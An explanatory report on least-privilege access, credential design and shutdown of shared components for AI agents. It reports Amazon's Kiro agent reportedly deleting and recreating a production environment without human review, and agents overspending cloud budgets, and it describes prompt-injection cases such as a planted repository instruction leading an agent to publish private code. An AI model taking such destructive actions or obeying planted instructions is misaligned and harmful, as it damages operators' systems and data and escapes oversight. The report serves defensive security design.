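# Least-privilege access for AI agents and the shutdown of components that others depend on

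## What an agent acts as, what it can reach, and what depends on it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, such as reading a file, querying a database, sending a message or starting another program. The systems that receive these requests restrict who can make them, so the agent needs an account or role to act under and a secret that proves it may use it. Least privilege is the rule that this account should have only the permissions the current job requires. Organisations tend to give agents many more. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a common enterprise arrangement in which an agent has a fixed set of credentials, chosen at deployment to cover everything its role might ever need, that stays in force whatever the agent is doing.

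Shared access can also make it harder to stop an agent without disrupting other work. If other programs use the same credential, or other teams' work runs through the same service, ending the agent's access may end theirs too. At OpenAI in mid-2026, for example, many workloads shared one credential and one package service. How much an operator can shut down separately depends largely on how access was divided beforehand.

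### One request, from identity to effect

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that a developer has connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, and asked to summarise the open issues of one repository. The model produces a structured call to a tool, such as one that lists issues, but this output has no effect on GitHub by itself. The program hosting the model passes the call to a tool server, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The tool server then sends GitHub a web request with a token attached. A token is a string of characters that works like a password. It is one kind of credential, which is any secret that proves an identity to a service.

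GitHub now checks whose token it is (authentication) and whether that identity may perform the requested action (authorization). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two checks because an agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. If both checks pass, GitHub returns the list of issues or, for a write, changes the repository. The result goes back to the model and influences its next call.

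In this example the developer has delegated authority to the agent, which uses the developer's own token, so GitHub identifies it as the developer. The operator could instead give the agent a service identity, an account or role under which the software itself authenticates. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend something close to this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, an entity that receives permissions in its own name, with its own keys. This matters when something goes wrong, because with the developer's token, GitHub's logs attribute the agent's actions to the developer, and revoking the token also breaks any of the developer's scripts that use it.

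A token's scope is the range of actions it allows. A classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. The summary needs two read-only tools on one repository. The rest is standing access, permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it. A per-task grant would cover reading that one repository and would end with the summary. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can express this limit well enough, but the access an agent needs changes from task to task, as Parkinson and colleagues point out. Fixing a failing build requires writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Somebody has to issue a new grant each time, and a broad token issued once avoids that work.

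A grant is the decision to allow something, and a credential is what lets the holder use that grant. One credential can carry many grants, and several programs can hold copies of the same credential. Surapani and colleagues note that possession of a static key is enough to use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised copy.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of these is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, because an accident or error can spoil only what the program had permission to touch. Saltzer and Schroeder add that if few programs hold a privilege,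 auditors have few programs to examine when someone misuses it.

Under the less famous principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimise whatever several users share and all depend on. Information can pass from one user to another through a shared part, and a part that serves every user has to satisfy all of them, which is harder than satisfying one or two. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a new function that could go in either the supervisor, which is the core of the operating system that all users share, or a library routine that each user runs as though it were their own. They prefer the library because a user who distrusts the routine can replace it or do without it.

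The original concern was security, so applying the argument to shutdown is an inference, though a small one. A user can stop using a private copy of a routine at any time, but the supervisor's version is either on or off for everyone.

Least privilege concerns what an agent can reach, and least common mechanism concerns what is hard to shut down. An organisation can satisfy either without the other. An agent that can only download packages from one internal server has very little privilege, but if fifty other programs download from that server, shutting it down to stop the agent would stop them too. Conversely, a team might give an agent its own database, which the team could shut down without asking anyone, but with a credential that also gives access to the payroll.

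Practice falls well short even of least privilege, the better-known principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code), 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. These figures are better evidence of how common excess permissions are than of how dangerous they are. A permission that went unused during the measurement period may still be needed once a year, and a single harmless permission is enough to make a workflow over-privileged.

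### The confused deputy

A list of an agent's permissions, however carefully trimmed, leaves out what the agent can get other programs to do. The classic example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. SYSX also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

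The checks had worked correctly, since the compiler had the right to write to the billing file even though the user did not. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. He explains that checking for the billing file's name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and that refusing the whole directory would shut out people entitled to use it. The staff added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

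Hardy's preferred fix is to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. The user cannot supply one for the billing file because he never had one.

An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it holds more authority than whoever or whatever is steering it. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Unlike in the Tymshare case, the request arrives in the material the agent was reading. Similarly, in the GitHub arrangement described above, an instruction planted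 in a public repository reportedly steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented this.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "domain" for the objects a principal may access directly. Transitive reach is wider and covers everything an identity can affect, including through services that act on its behalf. The billing file was outside the Tymshare user's domain but within his transitive reach. Parkinson and colleagues use a similar concept, "effective authority", which covers every operation on every resource that an agent can cause a deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server. Effective authority is hard to calculate exactly because it depends on what each intermediary will do when asked. Their design makes a conservative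 estimate from the grants in force, but it excludes undeclared credentials and channels, so it would miss a forgotten account with broad rights.

### One graph, read in two directions

Suppose a company runs an agent, a package service (a server that stores and distributes software libraries), a database, and two workloads unrelated to the agent: a training job and an invoicing website. The agent downloads libraries from the package service and may also publish to it. The training job installs its libraries from the package service each time it starts. The package service keeps its catalogue in the database and logs in with its own credential, which allows writing to every table. The invoicing website keeps customer records in the same database.

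In a diagram with an arrow from each program to whatever it calls, the agent and the training job each point to the package service, and the package service and the website each point to the database.

The agent's reach is everything found by following the arrows forward from it, first the package service and then the database. A review of the agent's own permissions would find no database access, but if a badly formed package name can make the package service write to the wrong table, the customer records are within the agent's transitive reach. Some effects also travel against the arrows, as data. If the agent publishes an altered library, the training job installs it at its next start. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an invented but plausible case of this kind, in which other agents gradually come to rely on and trust a procurement agent's outputs.

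Following the arrows backwards from a component leads to its dependants, the workloads that stop or degrade when it goes down. No arrow points at the agent, so stopping it affects only its own work. The agent and the training job both depend on the package service, and everything else depends on the database, directly or through the package service. The damage may not show at once. A running training job already has its libraries and may continue for days, but the next one fails to start.

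The graph should also include credentials. If the agent and the training job log in to the package service with the same token, both depend on it, and revoking it to stop the agent also stops the training job from installing anything. Giving each its own token with the same permissions lets the operator cut off the agent alone. The agent's reach stays the same, so reviewers who check only for excess permissions would see no improvement.

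All this assumes that someone can draw the graph. Surapani and colleagues warn of "shadow agents", which are automations that nobody registered and that run on shared keys or on a person's own access. The service that such an agent uses may see only a generic key. An operator tracing arrows backwards from that service would miss the agent, and might learn of it only when something stopped working.

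### Why agents strain the older practice

Engineers can often work out in advance which permissions ordinary software needs. A conventional service account runs a stable program against predefined resources, so someone can read the code, or watch it run for a month, and list what it needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that an Android or iOS app declares its permissions, and the user must grant them before the app can use certain features or data. The paper finds only limited privilege management in current agents and gives the example of IronClaw, a system with four coarse permissions.

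An agent chooses its tool calls at run time, based on a goal in ordinary language, and the result of one call can change the next. A colleague can infer a good deal from an instruction such as "triage these tickets", but it gives an access-control system almost nothing to enforce, because it doesn't specify which tickets the agent may handle or whether it may close them or write to customers. The available tools can also change. If a tool server adds an email function, the agent gains access to it although nobody has deployed new code, and Surapani and colleagues want a fresh approval when that happens. The dependency graph can change too, because an agent may need a service this week that it didn't use last week.

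Operators also can't count on the model to pick the tool with the least privilege. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models chose over-privileged tools more often after transient failures. Operators could ask a person to approve each extension of access. One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such prompts, which could mean that they clicked carelessly or that most of the requests were reasonable.

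### Four ways of stopping

If the agent in the example starts publishing packages nobody asked for, "shut it down" could mean any of four things. The joint guidance recommends interrupting an agent, isolating it and revoking its rights under separate headings, which makes sense because these act on different parts of the graph.

The operator can stop the process, which ends the running agent without anyone else in the example noticing. In further advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for mechanisms to interrupt or halt agent operations where necessary. But stopping the process leaves the token valid, so an agent restarted by a scheduler, a sub-agent launched earlier, or a thief with a copy of the token can keep publishing.

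Revoking the credential makes the package service refuse the token, whoever presents it. But the agent may keep running and may hold other tokens, and services may continue to honour approvals they have stored. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to treat remembered permission checks with suspicion and to update them whenever authority changes. The exposure window, during which the agent retains some access, lasts from the decision to revoke access until every service refuses the agent. Revocation need not erase the agent's identity. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspended identities from retired ones and keep the audit records in either case.

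Isolating a service means cutting some or all of its network connections while it continues to run, so investigators can still examine the running machine. The operator could block the agent's connection to the package service and leave the training job's alone, or cut the package service off from the database. Blocking one caller but not another requires distinguishing their traffic, which may not be possible on the network if the agent and the training job reach the service through the same gateway.

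Shutting down the package service makes it unavailable to every caller. This is the most disruptive of the four measures, but the milder ones sometimes come too late. Once the agent has published altered packages, stopping its process or revoking its token leaves those packages on the server, where other programs can still download them. Someone then has to find and remove the packages, cut the service off from its callers, or shut it down. In the meantime, the training job cannot safely install its libraries.

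## Limiting a cloud role for an agent: Amazon's guidance and its Kiro outage

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, software usually acts under a role, which is an identity that has permissions but no permanent password or key. A program allowed to use the role gets temporary credentials from AWS and uses them until they expire. Policies attached to the role list which actions it may perform on which resources, such as reading items in one table. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system stores and checks these policies.

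When programs share a role, as when they share a credential, it is hard to stop only one of them. A shared role also tends to gain more permissions than any one program needs. AWS's Well-Architected Framework, a collection of design advice for customers, covers both problems in its part on agents.

### Where each limit goes

According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a single agent call can involve four identities. The agent identity is the agent's entry in a directory. The service identity is the role the agent runs as. The transaction identity is the call's context, carried in temporary credentials. When the agent is working for a person, the call also carries that person's user identity. In AWS's scheme, the service identity has broad limits, the transaction identity has limits for one operation, and the user identity has limits that depend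 on the person. The agent identity has no limits and mainly shows which agent acted.

For the service identity, AWS advises starting with no permissions, adding only what the work requires, and then attaching a permission boundary. The boundary is another policy on the same role. It grants nothing itself, but the role can't do anything outside it, whatever the role's own policy allows. This guards against later changes, because an agent that can edit policies might otherwise give itself more access, and an engineer in a hurry might widen the role to get rid of an error message. The boundary also has to withhold permission to change the boundary, or the agent could loosen it.

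The limits can differ for each task. A program that requests temporary credentials can attach a session policy, which narrows the role for that session only, and tags, which are labels that other policies can test. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Policies can also include conditions that restrict when a permission applies. A condition might require the call to come from the company's private network, so that credentials copied to a laptop elsewhere don't work. Other conditions might allow calls only during certain hours or only on resources tagged for agent use.

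Signed claims carry the user's limits to the service that holds the data. A claim is a statement inside a token, such as the user's name or team, and the signature lets the service check that a trusted issuer made the statement and that nobody has altered it. The service then uses the claims to decide what the user may see. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* contrasts this with letting the agent assume the user's role, which gives the agent all of the user's permissions for the length of the session and, like the developer's GitHub token, hides whether the user or the agent acted.

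### Why a request has to pass every layer

Each layer describes a set of permitted requests, and AWS allows a request only if it falls inside all of them:

allowed requests = role policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation policy

The organisation policy is a set of company-wide limits, which AWS calls service control policies, that cover every agent account. The conditions decide whether a permission in any of these policies applies to the request at hand. The check on the user's claims comes on top, at the service that holds the data. (Policies attached to the resource itself can complicate the formula, but the example below doesn't use any.)

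Adding refunds to the boundary therefore lets nobody issue refunds unless the role policy also allows them. An empty session policy would allow nothing, but a session without one gets everything the role allows, so the program that starts each task must attach one.

Suppose a support worker, Dana, asks an agent to handle ticket 88 from a customer called Ortiz. The role policy lets the agent read any customer's record and update any ticket, because it will serve all customers over a week. The boundary allows only the customer and ticket services. For this task, the session policy limits the agent to Ortiz's record and ticket 88. A condition requires calls to come from the company network. Dana herself can issue refunds but cannot open the records of business accounts, which another team handles.

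| Request | Role policy | Boundary | Session policy | Network condition | Dana's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ortiz's record | allows | allows | allows | met | allow |
| Update ticket 88 | allows | allows | allows | met | allow |
| Read another private customer's record | allows | allows | refuses | met | allow |
| Issue a refund | refuses | refuses | refuses | met | allow |
| Issue a refund, after someone has added refunds to the role and the session policy is missing | allows | refuses | absent | met | allow |
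| Read Ortiz's record with credentials copied to an outside machine | allows | allows | allows | not met | allow |
| Read a business customer's record, after Dana has asked for it by name | allows | allows | allows | met | refuse |

Only the first two requests succeed. The session policy doesn't help in the last row, because the program that wrote it took the customer's name from Dana's request. The refund rows show why it matters that the agent doesn't assume Dana's role. She can issue refunds, so an agent acting as her could too.

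IAM can restrict the agent to one customer's records only if it can distinguish between customers, for example by a tag or key on each record. If the agent reaches the records through a single login to an ordinary database, the database or the service in front of it has to enforce the restriction.

The table also leaves out what happens after a permitted request. Suppose the finance department runs a program that pays a refund whenever a ticket carries the label "refund approved". The agent may update ticket 88, so it can add the label, and the finance program then pays with its own authority. The agent has caused a refund even though every layer worked. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, and the remedy is to define "update a ticket" more exactly. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says in the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy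 for AI coding agents* that he would give a ticket-sorting agent write access only to routing and labels. In this company, even that would be too much unless the role could restrict which labels the agent can set.

Some agents don't belong to a single employee like Dana. Thakker's ticket-sorting agent works across every customer's tickets, so he has it run only under its own identity. The last column of the table then doesn't apply, and the role and session policies alone have to narrow the agent's access.

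### Ceilings on combinations

A permission boundary applies to each request separately, but some dangers come from combining permissions that are harmless on their own. If an agent can read customers' emails, read private records and send replies, a stranger's email containing hidden instructions can make it send the records out. Thakker describes a similar exercise, in which a support agent's ordinary replies leak other customers' data a few records at a time over a week.

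Parkinson and colleagues propose a ceiling that would cover such cases. In their design, every permission has properties, such as exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, or a channel to the outside. The ceiling lists sets of properties that one session may never combine. Before granting a permission, the issuer adds its properties to those of every permission the session has held, and refuses if the total contains a forbidden set. Giving a permission back doesn't remove its properties from the total, because the agent may retain what it read.

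So a session that has read a stranger's email and a customer's record could not then acquire permission to send mail. This is safe but awkward, since a support agent's job is to answer customers. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their ceiling would block some legitimate work, and suggest either an exception approved by the owner or a trusted step that cleans the material before a separate session uses it. Thakker suggests that support agents send replies through a channel that someone controls. The ceiling also depends on correct labels. If someone has wrongly labelled a tool as having no outside channel, the ceiling would not block the forbidden combination. Nobody has yet shown how well the design works in practice, and Parkinson and colleagues present it as a research proposal.

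### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's own engineers had an accident with an over-broad role that affected Cost Explorer, the tool that shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out certain changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary for Reuters. They also relayed that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, and that Kiro made the changes without human intervention.

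Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of 39 geographic Regions and did not affect computing, storage or databases. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts agree on the service, the month and the involvement of a single Region. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, so that detail rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources. Three employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected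 AWS "entirely false", though according to The Decoder it had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the second incident affected only Amazon's internal systems.

Amazon's case for calling this an access problem is reasonable. A spokesperson said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, which suggests Kiro was working with the engineer's access. If the role had not allowed deletion of the environment, the agent's attempt would have produced an error message. A person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand or with a script. Amazon therefore called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

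Critics inside Amazon thought the agent's freedom mattered. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that such access called for peer review with or without AI. Her criticism is closer to Amazon's diagnosis than to the insiders', but it makes that diagnosis less flattering to the company, because an over-broad production role is itself a failure.

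If the newspaper's sources are right, both causes were necessary. The role allowed the deletion, and the agent chose it with nobody there to object. An engineer with the same permissions might well have made the same choice, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment to fix a fault in it, and might have asked a colleague. Amazon seems to have seen the value of such a pause, since the safeguards it added include mandatory peer review for production access, which has a second person check a decision before it takes effect. This would have caught Kiro's decision even with such a broad role.

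A tighter role might not have prevented the outage. Rebuilding an environment involves deleting the old one, so an agent whose work includes rebuilding needs that permission, and no access rule can allow sensible rebuilds while blocking reckless ones. Thakker suggests that agents that change infrastructure have separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The agent may write the change and test the plan, and the change then goes through the same review as a human's.

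The damage stayed small partly because Cost Explorer only reports on other services, and according to Amazon, none of those services stopped when it did. The division into Regions also helped, since Cost Explorer kept working in the other 38. Neither limit came from the agent's permissions. If the same role had reached a component that other services needed to run, the same decision would have affected many more services.

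The argument continued in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents at Amazon, while the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI.

By August, one of the teams behind Kiro was letting an agent investigate production alarms but leaving decisions to people. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an alarm in the middle of the night. The agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call then decided what to do. He reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and that the team can put controls on the rest. For this kind of work, asking a person about every write would interrupt the agent about once in 32 calls. The figure comes from a company blog about its own product, and diagnosis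 involves more reading than most jobs, so a coding agent would have to ask far more often.

### How much access goes unused

The engineer's excess permissions were not unusual. The earlier figure that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions comes from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, according to the references in Parkinson and colleagues. Joy Chik summarised the report's findings that March in a Microsoft post announcing new identity products. The finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows were over-privileged comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, who presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

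Both figures describe the staff accounts, service accounts and build jobs of 2022 and 2023, so they predate most of today's agents. Microsoft sells tools for finding unused permissions, which is a reason for some caution about the 1% figure. The GitHub figure comes from academic research.

According to Parkinson and colleagues, excess access persists because the people who hold it never use most of it. Nobody notices that an engineer has permission to delete an environment if the engineer never deletes one. An agent attached to that engineer's account is more likely to use the permission, because it looks for any available route to its goal and has no habit of avoiding certain commands. Even if agents make no more mistakes per action than people do, they may try actions that people with the same access would not.

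### Trimming a role from its logs

AWS CloudTrail logs calls to AWS services, and IAM Access Analyzer can use that log to generate a narrower policy. The operator lets the agent work for a while, the tool lists the actions in the log, and the operator removes all others from the role. AWS recommends repeating this review every quarter. For an agent that does the same few things every day, the review will find most of the excess permissions.

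A log contains only what happened while it was running. If a job needs a certain action once a year on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that 90 days of logs contain no instance of it is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. Even a full year of logs would miss it 37% of the time. Actions this rare include restoring a backup, moving work to another Region and replacing a compromised key. Operators need these actions during incidents, so a role trimmed strictly by usage may fail then. One solution is to remove rare actions from the everyday role and grant them briefly on request, which AWS recommends for operations that need elevated permissions.

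Relying on the log can also leave the role with too many permissions. If an agent used a powerful tool where a weaker one would have done, the log shows the permission in use, so it stays in the role. An action prompted by an attacker's instruction looks the same in the log as one the job required. Someone has to ask why the agent made the call, and the log may not include the reason.

According to AWS, reviewing an agent's unused permissions is harder than reviewing a person's because new tools and prompts change what the agent does. A reviewer who finds a permission unused for three months can't tell whether it is left over from earlier work or needed for a feature due next week. The role also grows when the agent gets an access-denied error and an engineer adds the missing permission, but nobody checks whether the agent should have been making that request. Each addition is small, and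 AWS warns that no single review catches the gradual growth. A permission boundary limits how far the role can grow, although it doesn't stop permissions from accumulating within that limit.

### Shared keys, proxies and the question of which agent acted

An operator can trim a role based on its logged calls only if the log identifies which agent made each one. When several agents share a key, the log identifies only the key. The operator then can't tell what each agent needs, so the role has to cover all of them, and an investigator who finds a harmful call can't tell which agent made it. If one copy of the key leaks, every agent that holds it is exposed until the operator has replaced it everywhere. AWS places shared keys at the lowest of its five maturity levels.

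Many organisations put a credential proxy between their agents and the services those agents use. The agent sends its request without a credential, and the proxy adds the credential and passes the request on. A hijacked agent can't leak the key because it never receives it. Some services accept only a fixed key, and Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep that key out of the agent.

An agent can use a key it never sees if a proxy attaches the key to its requests. Thakker considers a proxy a confused deputy if it does this for any request, because a hijacked agent can then misuse the key just by sending one. If the proxy uses one credential for all agents, the service's logs also don't show which agent made a request. He argues that a proxy concentrates authority, and so needs a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of permitted destinations. He prefers a proxy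 that checks which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential for that call alone, and attaches it to the outgoing request.

AWS's own gateway for agent tools has a version of this problem, because each gateway runs under a single role that needs every permission that any tool behind it requires. AWS advises operators to configure credentials separately for each tool and to pass the user's identity through, so that the services behind the gateway can apply that user's limits. The user's identity shows which person a call was for, but if that person has three agents running, it may not show which agent made the call.

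An operator's ability to stop one agent alone depends on the same details. If each agent logs in to the proxy under its own name, the operator can block one there and leave the others working, even though they all share a key to the service behind it and would be harder to separate there. If the agents are anonymous to the proxy as well, the operator has to withdraw the shared key from all of them. Thakker's questions for a team rehearsing an incident include whether it can tie the activity to one agent, and whether it can stop that agent without taking down customer support.

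In the most expensive agent incident he had seen that year, several agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Permissions like those discussed so far might not have prevented it, because they limit which actions an agent may take but not how many times it may take them.

Amazon announced products for both problems on 1 December 2026. IAM for Agents will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). It was still unclear the following day how these identities will relate to the roles that customers already use, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent that has its own identity but a broad role can do as much harm as before. The other product, Bedrock Gateway, lets a company set a spending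 limit on AI models for each user, group or role, and blocks further requests once the limit is reached. If five agents share a role's limit, one runaway agent can use up the budget and block the other four.

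## Granting permissions for one task at a time: designs and test results

Even a trimmed role has to cover everything an agent does between reviews, so any one task uses only a small part of the role's permissions. Granting permissions separately for each task avoids this, and AWS session policies can do it, but each grant requires a decision about which permissions to include. An agent may start hundreds of tasks a day, too many for a person to make that decision each time, so researchers have tried to automate it.

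### From a request to a grant

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in one GitHub repository. Before the agent gets any access, its run has to prove which workload it is to the issuer, the component that hands out credentials. A static key would be weak proof, since a copy works equally well. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger method. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so a stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere.

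The issuer then needs a list of permissions, which a component outside the agent derives from the developer's request before the agent has read anything. For the broken build, the list might cover reading the build log and the code, and writing to that one repository. The component also drops anything above the agent's permission ceiling.

Next, the issuer turns the list into a short-lived credential. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, an app registered with GitHub can already obtain a token that lasts an hour and works only for named repositories and permissions.

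Once the agent starts work, each service checks each call. In a July 2026 post on least privilege for agents, Microsoft advises having every tool and service re-check the agent's role and scope, even if the program coordinating the agent has already done so. A single service that skips the check gives an attacker a way in. Surapani and colleagues want the check to also cover what prompted the call. The token in this example allows any write to the repository, so a service that checks only the token can't distinguish the repair from a write suggested by a line that somebody planted in the build log.

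When the build passes, the issuer withdraws the permissions. If the withdrawal fails, the token still expires within the hour. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. Withdrawing a grant mid-task is harder, and the next section covers it.

### Why the agent can't set its own scope

The simplest design lets the agent ask for whatever permissions it needs, since it has the most information about how the work is going, but this is unsafe if a planted instruction can take over the agent. Older capability systems used a similar design. Noyan explains that they trusted a program to hold its own credentials and to pass on weaker ones when it delegated work. A language model agent that has been taken over will request what the planted instruction requires and may give a plausible reason. A component that reads only the user's request is not exposed to the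 planted text.

Noyan accepts that this protection fails if an attacker can alter the task description, because the component will then grant too much. An attacker could do this without breaking in, for example when a user pastes in a stranger's email and asks the agent to deal with it. Another problem arises when an agent divides a job among sub-agents. It writes their task descriptions itself, so deriving permissions from those descriptions would let an agent set the scope after all. A sub-agent's permissions therefore have to stay within those granted for the original request.

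Noyan also argues that the component can be much weaker than the agent it restricts, because predicting permissions from a request is a narrow task that doesn't get harder as agents improve. This seems right for routine requests, but it is less convincing for a request like "find out why sales fell", where much of the work is figuring out what access is needed.

### Noyan's test of a permission classifier

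Noyan's September 2026 experiment used an invented company with six departments and 600 tasks. Each task was labeled with the minimum it needed from a list of 15 possible permissions, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. An independent expert's labels matched these almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.967, where 1 means complete agreement).

In Noyan's design, a task gets a permission only if three checks allow it. A role ceiling lists the permissions the department may ever use. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, uses the task description to predict which permissions the task needs. A short set of rules then forbids certain dangerous combinations.

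The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. It gives each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permission if the score meets a threshold. Noyan recommends a threshold of 0.8 for the most dangerous permissions and 0.4 for the least dangerous.

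To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. The baseline, an agent with all 15 permissions, has a total weight of 31. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the weight, and the ceiling and the classifier together removed 84.4%.

The second figure counts every permission removed, including ones the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline also makes the reduction look larger than it would be at the many companies that already limit agents by role. Compared with agents that already had the role ceiling, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the remaining weight.

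Error rates were also high. At the recommended setting, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%, because the ceiling blocked two permissions that tasks needed. In the main comparison, which used a slightly looser setting, the classifier also granted unnecessary permissions in 23% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that Noyan prompted with six examples, withheld necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%.

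Before running the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

The unnecessary grants were concentrated in certain permissions, and permission to read the database alone accounted for 34% of their total weight. Noyan attributes this more to the list of permissions than to the classifier, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive tables, and no classifier can grant only part of it. Splitting that permission by sensitivity should help. In a related change, replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases raised precision to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks lacking a permission to 18%. The wrongly withheld permissions were spread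 almost evenly over twelve types, so there is no similarly simple fix for them.

The rules against dangerous combinations removed no permissions while the classifier was working. Noyan then tested the rules without the classifier. They reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules would block far fewer legitimate tasks if the system applied them only when an agent tried to use the second permission, but Noyan has not tested that version.

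The experiment measured how well a classifier predicts labels. No agent carried out the tasks, so it did not measure how often an agent would have found another way to finish. All the tasks were legitimate, so it did not test deliberately misleading requests either. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may partly have learned what each department usually needs. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the 21% could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

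### Conseca and deciding later

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in 2025, also uses a model to write policies, but accounts differ on when it writes them. Noyan says it generates a policy each time the agent attempts an action and then checks the action against that policy. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* describes the policies as task-specific, and the subtitle of Tsai and Bagdasarian's paper, *A Policy for Every Purpose*, fits that description better.

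A policy written for each action can take account of what has happened since the task began. If the build turns out to have failed because of a second repository, a later policy can allow the agent to read that repository, whereas Noyan's classifier would have had to predict this need from the original request. But by then the agent has read logs, comments and other people's code, and if any of that reaches the model that writes the policy, an attacker may be able to influence the policy. Noyan's classifier finishes before the agent can encounter such material.

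If Conseca writes one policy for the whole task, the two designs are more alike and differ mainly in what they control. Noyan's system withholds the credential, while Conseca checks calls against a policy. The credential behind those calls may allow more than the policy does, and an attacker who gets around the check can use everything the credential allows.

### Finding out by experiment: PRISM

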